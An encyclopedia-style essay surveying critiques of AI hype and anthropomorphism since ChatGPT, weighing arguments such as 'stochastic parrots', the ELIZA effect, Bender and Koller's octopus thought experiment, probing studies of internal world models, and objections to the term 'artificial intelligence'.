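# Critiques of AI hype, anthropomorphism and AGI since ChatGPT

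## Background: how language models work and what critics mean by hype

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. They usually then train it further. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, an LLM with a chat interface. Companies, journalists and some researchers soon described such systems as thinking machines, or as early steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks. A group of scholars responded that companies were selling text synthesizers as minds. They called this hype, meaning claims about AI systems that go beyond the evidence, and the practices that spread such claims. They also objected to anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits such as thought, feeling or intent to a system, either in how people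 describe it or in how a company designs it.

### The critics

In a 2021 paper, Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and three co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known slogan of the debate. Two of the co-authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, are AI ethics researchers who together led a team on the subject at Google. Gebru left the company in December 2020 in a dispute over the paper; she says Google fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021 and accused her of moving confidential documents out of the company. Bender later wrote *The AI Con* with Alex Hanna, a sociologist. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil*.

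These critics disagree with one another, sometimes sharply. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) declines to define AI because, she argues, the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor offer three criteria: whether a task would take a person effort or training, whether the system's behaviour emerged from data or came directly from a programmer's code, and whether the system acts with some autonomy and flexibility. Bender contrasts these with an essay by Ali Alkhatib, who thinks that technical criteria miss the point and that AI is an ideological project for moving authority away from individuals and towards centralized power. Bender also criticizes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of LLMs, for calling the brain a biological computer.

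The differences between critics matter when judging who was right. A model that solves hard problems is evidence against the claim that text prediction could never achieve this. It is much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, whose case against snake oil is compatible with some AI working well, and it has little bearing on Alkhatib's complaint, which is about power.

Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces AI hype back to the 1950s. (She is a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, not to be confused with Margaret Mitchell.) In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, a primitive neural network, to lead to a machine that could walk, talk and reproduce itself. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Critical government reports and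 funding cuts brought on the first "AI winter" in the 1970s, and a second came in the late 1980s. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

That history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it doesn't show whether any particular one is wrong. The year before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell herself listed "conversational companions" in her abstract among the technologies that had turned out much harder to develop than expected.

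### Predicting the next token

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the unfinished sentence "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It might give 0.5 to "mat", 0.2 to "floor", 0.1 to "sofa" and tiny amounts to tens of thousands of others. A program then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities. If it draws "floor", it adds the token to the text and runs the model again on "The cat sat on the floor". The program repeats this step hundreds of times to produce a reply of several paragraphs. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce different answers. Developers can adjust how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens.

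The probabilities come from pretraining. Developers feed the network a huge body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the text continued with "mat", a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, while a probability of 0.001 gives one of about 6.9. An automatic procedure slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

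This objective rewards predicting text whether or not the text is true, so a false statement that people often write is a good prediction. But many facts also help with prediction. A model that has encoded which city is the capital of Mongolia, for example, will do better on text about Mongolia. Much of the argument over LLMs is about how far learning to predict text leads them to encode facts.

### What further training adds

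Pretraining alone produces a "base" model, which only continues text. The journalist Kelsey Piper demonstrated this in a 2026 column for The Argument, *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She installed the base version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". The output continued the sentence as though from the middle of a history book, describing an invented man who was "the first president ever to resign under fire" and who won election to Congress in 1887. No American president resigned before 1974. When she added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 produced a rambling passage about a Mrs. Taylor and her old letters. Given the same request, Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrote a clumsy poem whose first line correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes.

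The techniques that account for the difference are called post-training. In instruction tuning, developers collect many examples of a request followed by a good response and continue training the model on them. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on text chosen so that an answer follows a question. Piper points out that on the open internet, a question is often followed by something other than an answer.

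Next, people compare different responses to the same prompt and mark which they prefer. Developers usually train a separate model to predict those preferences, then adjust the LLM so that its responses score higher. This process, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes chatbots more accurate and more polite, and teaches them to refuse some requests. However, raters can prefer a pleasing answer to a correct one. Bender treats RLHF mainly as a labour issue. She counts rating among the many kinds of human work that AI companies hide or underpay, and contrasts it with the financial success of firms such as Mercor, which supplies doctors, lawyers and other specialists to label data and reached a reported valuation of $10 billion in late 2025.

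Since 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning with checkable tasks. The model generates many attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, and a program checks which attempts reach the right answer or pass the tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. No person has to write or approve a solution. Describing LLMs as imitators of human text fits this stage less well than pretraining, because the score depends on whether the answer works, not on whether it resembles human writing.

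Piper thinks it is false to call a chatbot a next-token predictor after its later training, and calls the label "highbrow misinformation". One reader replied beneath the column that every LLM predicts tokens at every stage, that later training only shifts the probabilities, and that almost all the information is in the base model. The reader is right that a chatbot still generates its output by sampling one token at a time. But Piper is right that the probabilities no longer estimate what a typical document would contain next, since they now reflect what the developer's training rewarded.

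But her claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from post-training goes too far, and the GPT-2 demonstration cannot support it. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, as she admits, so the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of size. Larger base models such as GPT-3 could often answer factual questions correctly if the prompt began with a few sample questions and answers. Users lacked a reliable way to get at what these models had already encoded.

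### Tools and agents

A chatbot on its own only produces text. Developers can connect it to tools by having it output commands in a fixed format, which an ordinary program carries out. That program might search the web, open a file or run code. It then adds the result to the model's input, and the model generates the next command. An LLM connected to tools and run in a loop like this is an agent.

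Piper used one such agent, Claude Code, to fetch GPT-2, which took under five minutes. She was also using it to modify a video game. When the game crashed, she typed that there was a screenshot of the error on her desktop. The agent found the image, read the error message and changed the code, after which the game ran. This loop gives the system results from outside the text, which pretraining does not. If the code crashes, the error message becomes input for the next attempt. Critics who say that LLMs lack grounding, a connection between words and something beyond language, have to decide whether this feedback counts as grounding.

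Her story is one person's good experience, and the reader who objected to the column had a worse one. Neither anecdote shows how often such work succeeds. The reader used an Anthropic model through a different program to add a major feature to a project, spent a long time on subtle bugs, and judged the result break-even at best.

### The ELIZA effect

The critics' account of why people overrate chatbots goes back to a program that Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described in *ELIZA* (1966). The program held typed conversations in English by searching each sentence for a keyword and applying a rule attached to that word. Given "It seems that you hate me", a rule for "you" would take whatever word came between "you" and "me" and put it into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you". Some keywords had priority over others. "Everybody"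 outranked "I", so a complaint about everybody could trigger the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". If there was no keyword, the program could print "Please go on" or return to an earlier remark. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50 keywords.

Weizenbaum's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, a setting he chose because the user would supply the knowledge the program lacked. If a therapist responds to news of a boat trip with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the remark has a purpose, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, although he had wanted his paper to dispel the illusion by explaining the program's rules plainly.

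The most famous user was his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew that it was a machine. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) collects his accounts of her from 1967 and 1976. He concluded that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called this tendency the ELIZA effect. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined it in 1995 as people's susceptibility to reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols assembled by a computer.

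The original episode is weak evidence. Weizenbaum did not say how many subjects he failed to convince. The Eliza Archaeology project found several versions of the published sample conversation, with signs that someone had edited it for print, and its researchers have wondered whether the "young lady" in it is a composite of different users. Writers often assume she was the secretary, perhaps wrongly. A wish for privacy is also not much of a sign of delusion, since people want privacy when writing in a diary too. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), who recovered ELIZA's lost source code, argue that it was a sophisticated platform and that the simple therapist people remember was only part of it.

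Bender uses linguistics to give the effect a firmer explanation. Readers work out what a writer was trying to convey by using what they believe about that person's knowledge and aims, rather than by simply decoding the words, so they have to imagine a mind behind the text. This works well when a person wrote it, but readers automatically do the same with fluent machine output and, in her view, imagine a mind that is not there. Chat windows and the pronoun "I" strengthen the illusion.

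This explains persuasively why feeling understood is poor evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show that a given system understands nothing. Hofstadter's definition contains the words "than is warranted", so calling a reaction to ChatGPT the ELIZA effect assumes that the user has overestimated the system's understanding, which is the point in dispute. Bender's further premise, that LLMs too manipulate only linguistic form, needs a separate argument. Weizenbaum thought the crucial question was whether a system could draw valid conclusions from what someone told it, which is a better test than conversation. ELIZA, which discarded almost all of its input, plainly could not.

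### Wishful mnemonics

Researchers can fool themselves as well, as Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, argued in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Programmers give parts of their code memorable names, or mnemonics. AI researchers had taken to naming theirs after the mental powers they hoped to produce, and McDermott called these names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND assumes what the research was supposed to show. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding.

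*Truly Part of You*, on Read the Sequences, repeats another of McDermott's examples. A program might store the statement that happiness is a state of mind as IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND), which looks like a small piece of knowledge. Renaming the second symbol gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which McDermott said "looks much more dubious". The reader had supplied the meaning from the English labels.

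Melanie Mitchell extended the point to the names of tests. Researchers had given names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation" to their benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. When programs beat the human scores, which typically came from paid online workers, the press reported that computers now read better than people. Many of these tests allowed shortcuts, so programs could use statistical patterns to get the right answer without the skill in the test's name. Mitchell disputes the defence that such terms are harmless shorthand among specialists, arguing that they mislead the public and can also shape how experts think about their own systems.

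In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that "reasoning" and "hallucinating" are also wishful mnemonics, and that writers should discuss what people can use a model for rather than what it is "good at".

McDermott's test works somewhat differently on an LLM than on the programs of 1976. An LLM has no loop that a programmer named UNDERSTAND, and its billions of weights have no English names to remove, but the product or the benchmark can be renamed. If a "reasoning model" were renamed G0034, the advertisement would lose its force, but the model would solve just as many unseen mathematics problems as before.

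## 2020–2022: The argument that language models have form without meaning

Bender's account of the ELIZA effect assumes that LLMs manipulate linguistic form without access to meaning. She and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, argued for that assumption in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They objected to researchers and journalists who credited models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, with understanding text. They concluded that "a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning". They meant this to hold in principle, however large the model.

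### The argument, premise by premise

By form, Bender and Koller mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people use the expressions to convey.
2. Communicative intents are about something outside language.
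3. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from it.
4. A language model learns from expressions alone.
5. Expressions alone do not show a learner which intents go with them.

It follows that a language model cannot learn meaning, and so cannot understand.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, the set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is an intent that a speaker can use e to convey. When someone says "Open the window!", e is the string of words and i concerns an actual window. The listener understands by working out i from e. Because the same words can serve many intents, Bender and Koller also give each expression a standing meaning, which stays constant across uses and which the listener combines with the context. A text corpus contains the expressions but not the intents they were used to convey.

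The argument depends mostly on the claim that expressions alone do not reveal the intents behind them. The absence of intents from the data does not prove this, because people often infer what they cannot observe from what they can. Astronomers, for example, have found planets from the wobble of a star. Bender and Koller defend the claim mainly with thought experiments.

### The octopus and the Java corpus

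In the best known of these, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and in time learns to predict how B will reply to A. O then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

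Bender and Koller grant that O could make convincing small talk. O has more difficulty when A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how it went. O has never come across a coconut or a rope and could not pick either out from a row of objects. O might send "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to reply to similar messages that way. A may well accept this reply, but only because A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that O has nothing useful to offer in this case.

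The other main example uses a programming language instead of English. Suppose developers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. Someone then asks the model what a given program will print. Bender and Koller expect the model to fail, because the code does not show what happens when a computer runs it.

The octopus story is persuasive partly because O has read so little. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger SE Gyges asks what would happen if O lived for a million years and read every text message ever sent. Bender and Koller had considered the objection that a system could learn meaning from enough text, and answered that the amount is irrelevant if none of it connects to the world. But the story treats two abilities as one. The first is picking out a coconut from a row of objects, which a system without eyes can't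 do. The second is giving A usable advice about sticks, which O might learn from text, since people have written a great deal about sticks, ropes and bears.

The prediction about advice has held up poorly. Gyges points to a 2023 test in which Microsoft researchers asked an early version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in a three-by-three grid and resting the laptop on top. Gyges says only that this version "supposedly" learned from text alone, and one good answer is little evidence of reliability. But the prediction was that the octopus could not give that kind of answer at all, except by luck.

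### "Three plus five equals"

In an appendix, Bender and Koller tried a simpler problem on a real model, GPT-2. They gave it the prompt "Three plus five equals", looked at five continuations, and concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". They did not define "pure", but they used "language model" to mean a system trained only to predict strings, so "pure" presumably rules out any other training.

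OpenAI had already published contrary results in May 2020, about six weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters and no training beyond next-token prediction. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved all 2,000 two-digit addition problems in a test set. It scored 80.2% on three-digit addition, about 25% on four-digit addition and under 10% on five-digit addition. A version with 13 billion parameters solved only half of the two-digit problems, which shows that generalizing from GPT-2 to "any" model was risky.

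GPT-3 still counts as a pure language model when its prompt includes worked examples, because the examples are just more text and don't change its weights. The problems used numerals instead of words, but it is hard to see how that could make the claim correct.

A better defence would be that GPT-3 had memorized the answers. OpenAI's researchers searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. Wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, which looks like a mistake in calculation. But the search covered only two ways of writing a sum and would have missed a table of results. In a case study in *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021), however, GPT-3 correctly added 12345678 and 87654321 to get 99999999, then gave the same answer for 12345678 plus 8765432, which is 21111110. The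 researchers guessed that it remembered examples and could not calculate. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) adds that accuracy on arithmetic closely tracked how often the numbers appeared in text, and that models split long numbers into tokens unpredictably, which makes them harder to add.

Later work suggests that a language model can use recall and calculation together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal pathways estimated the size of the answer, while another used the memorized fact that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95. Children who know their single-digit sums by heart also combine recall with a procedure.

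Chatbots now handle far harder mathematics, sometimes by running code, but most are not evidence against a claim about pure LMs, because their developers also train them on human ratings and checkable tasks. GPT-3's performance had already disproved the prediction in Bender and Koller's appendix about what a pure LM could do. They could still say that a correct sum does not amount to understanding on their definition.

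### The "stochastic parrot" passage

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) coined the argument's slogan, "stochastic parrots", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They devote most of the paper to other risks: the environmental harm and financial cost of ever larger models, training data too vast to document, bias against marginalized groups, and readers trusting fluent text for which nobody is accountable.

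*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argues that readers supply part of any coherence they find in machine output, drawing on the account of reading that Bender also uses to explain the ELIZA effect. It then defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot".

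Just before it defines the term "stochastic parrot", "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" denies that a model's text is based on communicative intent (someone trying to convey something), on "any model of the world", or on any model of the reader's state of mind. People who argue about whether language models are parrots often defend one of these three denials and attack another.

The paper gives the same reason for all three claims: the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine cannot do so. This is a serious reason to doubt that the model has any intent, and it has some bearing on whether the model represents the reader's state of mind. It has no bearing on whether the model represents the world, because a system could represent how chess pieces move without ever having shared a thought with anyone.

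To deny that language models have a world model, the paper has to rely on Bender and Koller and on experiments in which models lost their apparent skill once researchers removed accidental clues from the test questions. Those experiments did show that BERT-era models had relied on such clues in some benchmarks. But a handful of failed tests cannot establish the paper's much wider conclusion that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems.

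Bender and Margaret Mitchell both published clarifications of the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2026. According to the LessWrong post *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell now distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which she says are not stochastic parrots.

### Training on more than text

The grounding reply rejects the premise that a model learns from expressions alone. Gyges makes this case at length, arguing that every leading model since at least GPT-4 has learned from images paired with text, and many from audio and video as well. Developers also train models on whether their code runs, whether a program accepts their proofs, and what people think of their answers, which gives the models more than form to learn from.

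Bender and Koller had allowed for this, writing that meaning could conceivably be learned if form came "augmented with grounding data of some kind". Their examples included datasets in which people label whether one sentence follows from another. They also said that a Java corpus with unit tests, which run a program on a known input and check the result, would give a learner "partial grounding". Reinforcement learning on code provides the same kind of grounding on a far larger scale, using results from the model's own attempts. So by their own standard, their conclusion does not apply to the systems most people now use.

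Gyges goes too far when he says that Bender and Koller's argument, taken literally, shows that modern LLMs do have meaning. They allowed for learning only "to the extent that the communicative intent is represented in that data". Running code shows what a Java command does, and photographs show what a coconut looks like, but neither helps much with "I'm sorry", where the listener needs to know whether the speaker regrets something. The artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) also doubts that tools change much. He argues that a chatbot may look up whether a train has left, but the timetable reaches the model as text, like everything else in the prompt. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a person who reads the timetable also gets only text, and the important thing in both cases is whether that text changes when the train leaves.

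The concession about unit tests is a bigger problem for Bender and Koller's argument than they seem to have noticed, because unit tests are themselves text, and programmers keep them in the same GitHub projects as the code they check. If a line stating that a function returns 8 when given 3 and 5 counts as partial grounding for Java, then a web page stating that three plus five equals eight ought to count as partial grounding for "plus". Ordinary text is full of such statements. A corpus of pure form in their sense would need careful cleaning to remove them, and no developer has trained a leading model on one.

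There is also a dispute over which systems the argument covers. Gyges calls it obsolete on publication because systems that captioned images existed by 2015. That is unfair to a paper about models such as BERT and GPT-2, which learned from text. His objection to people who use the slogan today is stronger. He argues that it either covers only systems that predict strings, which excludes the leading models, or covers the leading models and rests on false premises. The original wording leaves the intended scope unclear. Bender and Koller wrote of systems trained "only" on string prediction, but Bender and colleagues left out "only" a year later, so a chatbot with further training could arguably still count.

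### What probes find inside

A second technical reply is that even if a model sees only sequences of symbols, something beyond the symbols can be recovered from them. This also challenges the denial of "any model of the world".

The classic case is Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight grid and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as A4, E6, B3. The training data included neither the board nor the rules. The philosophy paper *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the results to argue against the idea that such models look up stored answers. At its best, Othello-GPT made a legal move 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on a set that included those games. It still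 made a legal move 99.98% of the time, which a look-up table could not have done.

Good moves alone don't show what is happening inside the model, so the researchers used probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact, here the contents of each square, from the network's internal activity. The probes could recover the board, and when the researchers altered the internal activity to change a square, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. The model was therefore using the information, not merely storing it. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the board was encoded more simply than it first seemed. The network marked each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black or white, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to edit the encoding. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*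 (2025) extended the work to seven language models and again found that they recovered the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy.

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) came closer to the Java example. Jin and Rinard trained a model on 500,000 random programs that steer a robot around a small grid with commands such as "move" and "turnRight". Each program was preceded by five starting grids and the five resulting grids. The training data left out the steps in between. Given new pairs of grids, the trained model wrote a correct program 92.4% of the time. Probes could partly recover the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle blocked it at each hidden step. The best probe scored 82.3% and the simplest 63.2%.

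Critics of such work suspect that the probe learns the rules and the model contributes only a record of the commands. Jin and Rinard tested this by giving the commands different meanings and training new probes to track the robot under those meanings. If the model held only a record, the new probes should have done about as well as the originals, but they did worse. This is good evidence that the model had learned something about what the commands do. It does not refute the Java example as Bender and Koller stated it, because Jin and Rinard's corpus included inputs and outputs, which the imagined corpus lacked.

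Toy worlds are also much smaller than the real one. Evidence from full-sized models is patchier but supports the same conclusion. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found internal activity representing Texas before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that activity with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Claude is not a pure LM, so this result is more relevant to the claim that models stitch language together haphazardly than to the question of what a model can learn from text alone. For text-only models, Gyges cites Huh and colleagues (2024), who found that the internal representations of language models and vision models grow more alike as the models improve. He says this falsifies the parrot description. It certainly counts against "haphazardly", but the match Huh and colleagues measured was far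 from complete.

There is also evidence on the other side. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts that language models form internal game states and geographical coordinates, but calls them "often reactive rather than truly predictive" and notes that small changes to a problem can break them. It cites Vafa and colleagues (2024), who trained a model on New York taxi routes. The model gave good directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained roads that do not exist, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers forced detours.

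However, a flawed internal model of the world is still a model. The 2021 paper denied that there was "any model of the world", which is false as a general claim about language models. A more cautious claim, that these internal models are partial and sometimes unreliable, fits the evidence well.

### Intent and the definition of meaning

Neither reply shows that a model means anything by what it produces. A model can track an Othello board perfectly without intending to communicate anything. Critics can therefore reject the whole argument only by disputing its definition of meaning.

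Gyges calls that definition circular. If meaning is defined as a link to something outside language, and the training data is language, the conclusion follows whatever models turn out to do. This criticism isn't quite right, because the argument also depends on the claim that text gives no way to recover the link. That claim could be false, and the probing work suggests that to some extent it is. But he is right that the definition is optional. Some philosophers and linguists hold that patterns of use make up at least part of a word's meaning, and text is full of patterns of use. People learn what *habeas corpus* means, for example, from how the term is used, not from contact with a physical object.

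In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, the philosophers Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) offer new support for the role of intent, starting from ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying kind of bat, and says that a bat is stuck there. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention seems to have fixed what "bat" meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalize from such cases to all language, and argue that because an LLM has no such intentions, its sentences strictly mean nothing.

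One reply is that speakers can borrow meaning from their community. People can refer to Aristotle without having met him, so perhaps an LLM can defer to the people whose text it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that deferring still depends on somebody's intention. If Sita merely repeats an overheard remark about a bat, its meaning comes from the first speaker. An LLM that composes a new sentence usually has no first speaker to borrow from, unless the user's prompt supplies one. A defender of LLMs might answer that if a network's internal activity distinguishes the two kinds of bat and steers the rest of the reply accordingly, it is doing much of what an intention does. Probes can't settle whether that activity would then *be* an intention.

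Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, very little follows about what LLMs can do. They call the usefulness of LLMs unquestionable and accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from their output. Bender and Koller mistakenly expected that a system without communicative intents would also get arithmetic wrong.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* denies that language models have communicative intent or any model of the reader, and the second denial has held up less well than the first. Salvaggio, who is sympathetic to the paper, finds it the hardest of the paper's three denials to accept, because companies now use human ratings to fit a model's text to an imagined reader. He agrees that the system has no intent of its own and attributes the intent to the company that built it. His position is close to a test proposed in a footnote to the paper. The test is whether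 the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A law or a contract could change the answer, but better training does not.

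## 2022–2023: Objections to the term "artificial intelligence"

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning". Its executive director, Emily Tucker, argued in *Artifice and Intelligence* (2022) that "artificial intelligence" now serves mainly "to obfuscate, alienate, and glamorize". Research by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies public communication, had persuaded her that most people don't know what AI is but assume it is smarter than they are.

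Critics of the term often conflate three complaints: that it groups unlike systems together, that it implies a mind, and that it hides who is responsible for what a system does. These need separate answers, because a reply to one can leave the others unanswered.

### Unlike systems under one name

Bender traces the lumping back to 1955, when John McCarthy and three colleagues applied for funding for a summer project at Dartmouth College the following year. Their proposed topics included programming languages, the complexity of computations, artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, because McCarthy needed a name that would cover these topics, appeal to a funder and set the project apart from cybernetics, the neighbouring field associated with Norbert Wiener.

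Most grant applications are partly sales pitches, however, and a name's origin is weak evidence of what it means seventy years later. The applicants also connected their topics with a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender objects that calling this a conjecture saved them from defending it. That is a fair criticism of the proposal, but researchers can share a subject even if their founding conjecture is wrong.

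Her case is stronger for the present. People now apply "AI" to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, transcribe speech, recommend products, match photographs of faces, generate text and supposedly detect criminals from their faces. Bender argues that using a single name suggests a single technology that can learn anything. It also lets salespeople use the impression that chatbots make to sell other products. ChatGPT's release did not make criminal-detection programs any more valid, but a buyer who had just tried ChatGPT might have found the claims about them easier to believe.

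Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint in the introduction to *AI Snake Oil*, where they imagine a world in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, cars and spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. In Princeton Engineering's interview *‘AI Snake Oil’*, Narayanan said that ChatGPT has very little in common with the software a bank might use to calculate a credit score. Boulter's *Review of AI Snake Oil* (2026) calls "AI" a "plastic word", the linguist Uwe Pörksen's phrase for everyday words that pass through a science and return to ordinary speech with an air of authority and no clear meaning.

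Narayanan adds that people call something AI while it is new and its social effects are uncertain, then drop the label once it works well, as they did with spellcheck. If he is right, anyone who judges "AI" by what still carries the label will underrate the field's record.

In *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI*, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman (2023) argues that critics who speak of AI as one thing help to establish it as one. Even people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous share the assumption that it is a thing, and Suchman asks how it came to seem so obviously one. In a passage that the blogger Stephen Downes quotes, she attributes this impression to "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters", which lets people who are unsure what the term refers to assume that somebody else knows.

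Bender's own article is open to this charge, since its section headings include "AI is an ideology" and "AI is a parlor trick". She could answer that she is describing how people use an idea, as the article says. But Suchman's account also weakens the claim that "AI" names nothing coherent, because Suchman suggests reading it as a label for the currently dominant techniques, which extract statistical correlations from large datasets. That definition covers most of Bender's list, except older programs with hand-written rules, and is about as precise as many other names for families of technology.

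Bender's most testable claim is that the systems on her list are all separate and "all purpose-built", even where they share components. This was closer to the truth in 2021 than when she published it in 2026. Translating a letter, describing a photograph and fixing a computer program once required three systems, but a current chatbot can do all three with one model. Even GPT-3 could translate and add, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Bender treats "general-purpose" as part of the sales pitch, and companies do use it that way, but it also reasonably describes a single model that people use for thousands of tasks.

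For much work with language, images and code, general-purpose models therefore weaken the complaint that "AI" lumps different technologies together. They don't weaken it for credit scoring or for matching faces at a border, which organizations still usually do with specialized software. Better chatbots don't make a bank's credit model more accurate, so the comparison with vehicles still works for such cases.

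### The suggestion of a mind

The word "intelligence" attracts a different objection. At a 2025 symposium of the German chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery, Matzner argued that the word tempts people to compare machines with humans, although nobody has defined intelligence precisely even for humans (*Why we should abandon the term Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He pointed out that the machines Alan Turing used against German naval codes worked faster and more reliably than people could have. People generally don't call those machines AI, so outperforming humans can't be what earns the label. Bender objects to the concept of intelligence itself, which she traces to race science and the idea that a single number can represent a person's abilities.

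Martin Grundmann replied to Matzner that the word was "not entirely wrong", because these systems have properties that people would once have called intelligent. The two may understand "artificial" differently. Artificial light is real light, but artificial flowers are not flowers, and "artificial intelligence" can be read either way.

Switching to a more technical term doesn't fully solve the problem. Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI*, quoted in *AI is my big, strong friend* (Carrigan, 2023), notes that "machine learning" is more common in technical writing and "artificial intelligence" in marketing. Georgetown gave up "machine learning" as well, because "learning" sounds like something a computer does on its own. Tucker suggested "machine training", which at least implies a trainer. *The Language Labyrinth* (Rehak, 2021) objects to "training" too, along with "learning" and "deciding". Rehak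 fears that officials who believe a system can understand a case will let it decide on welfare benefits or court judgments.

### Responsibility

To illustrate the third complaint, Tucker rewrites the sentence "states use AI to verify the identities of people applying for unemployment benefits" to say that the states hire a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon Rekognition, a face-matching algorithm. Someone who has wrongly lost benefits can learn from her version, but not the original, which companies to ask about.

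One of Bender's examples is Albania, where Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that a chatbot named Diella would count as a cabinet minister. It would make decisions on public contracts, with the aim of preventing corruption. Bender argues that the government can automate these decisions if they are purely mechanical, but that if they need judgement, which she thinks far more likely, elected officials are shirking the work voters gave them.

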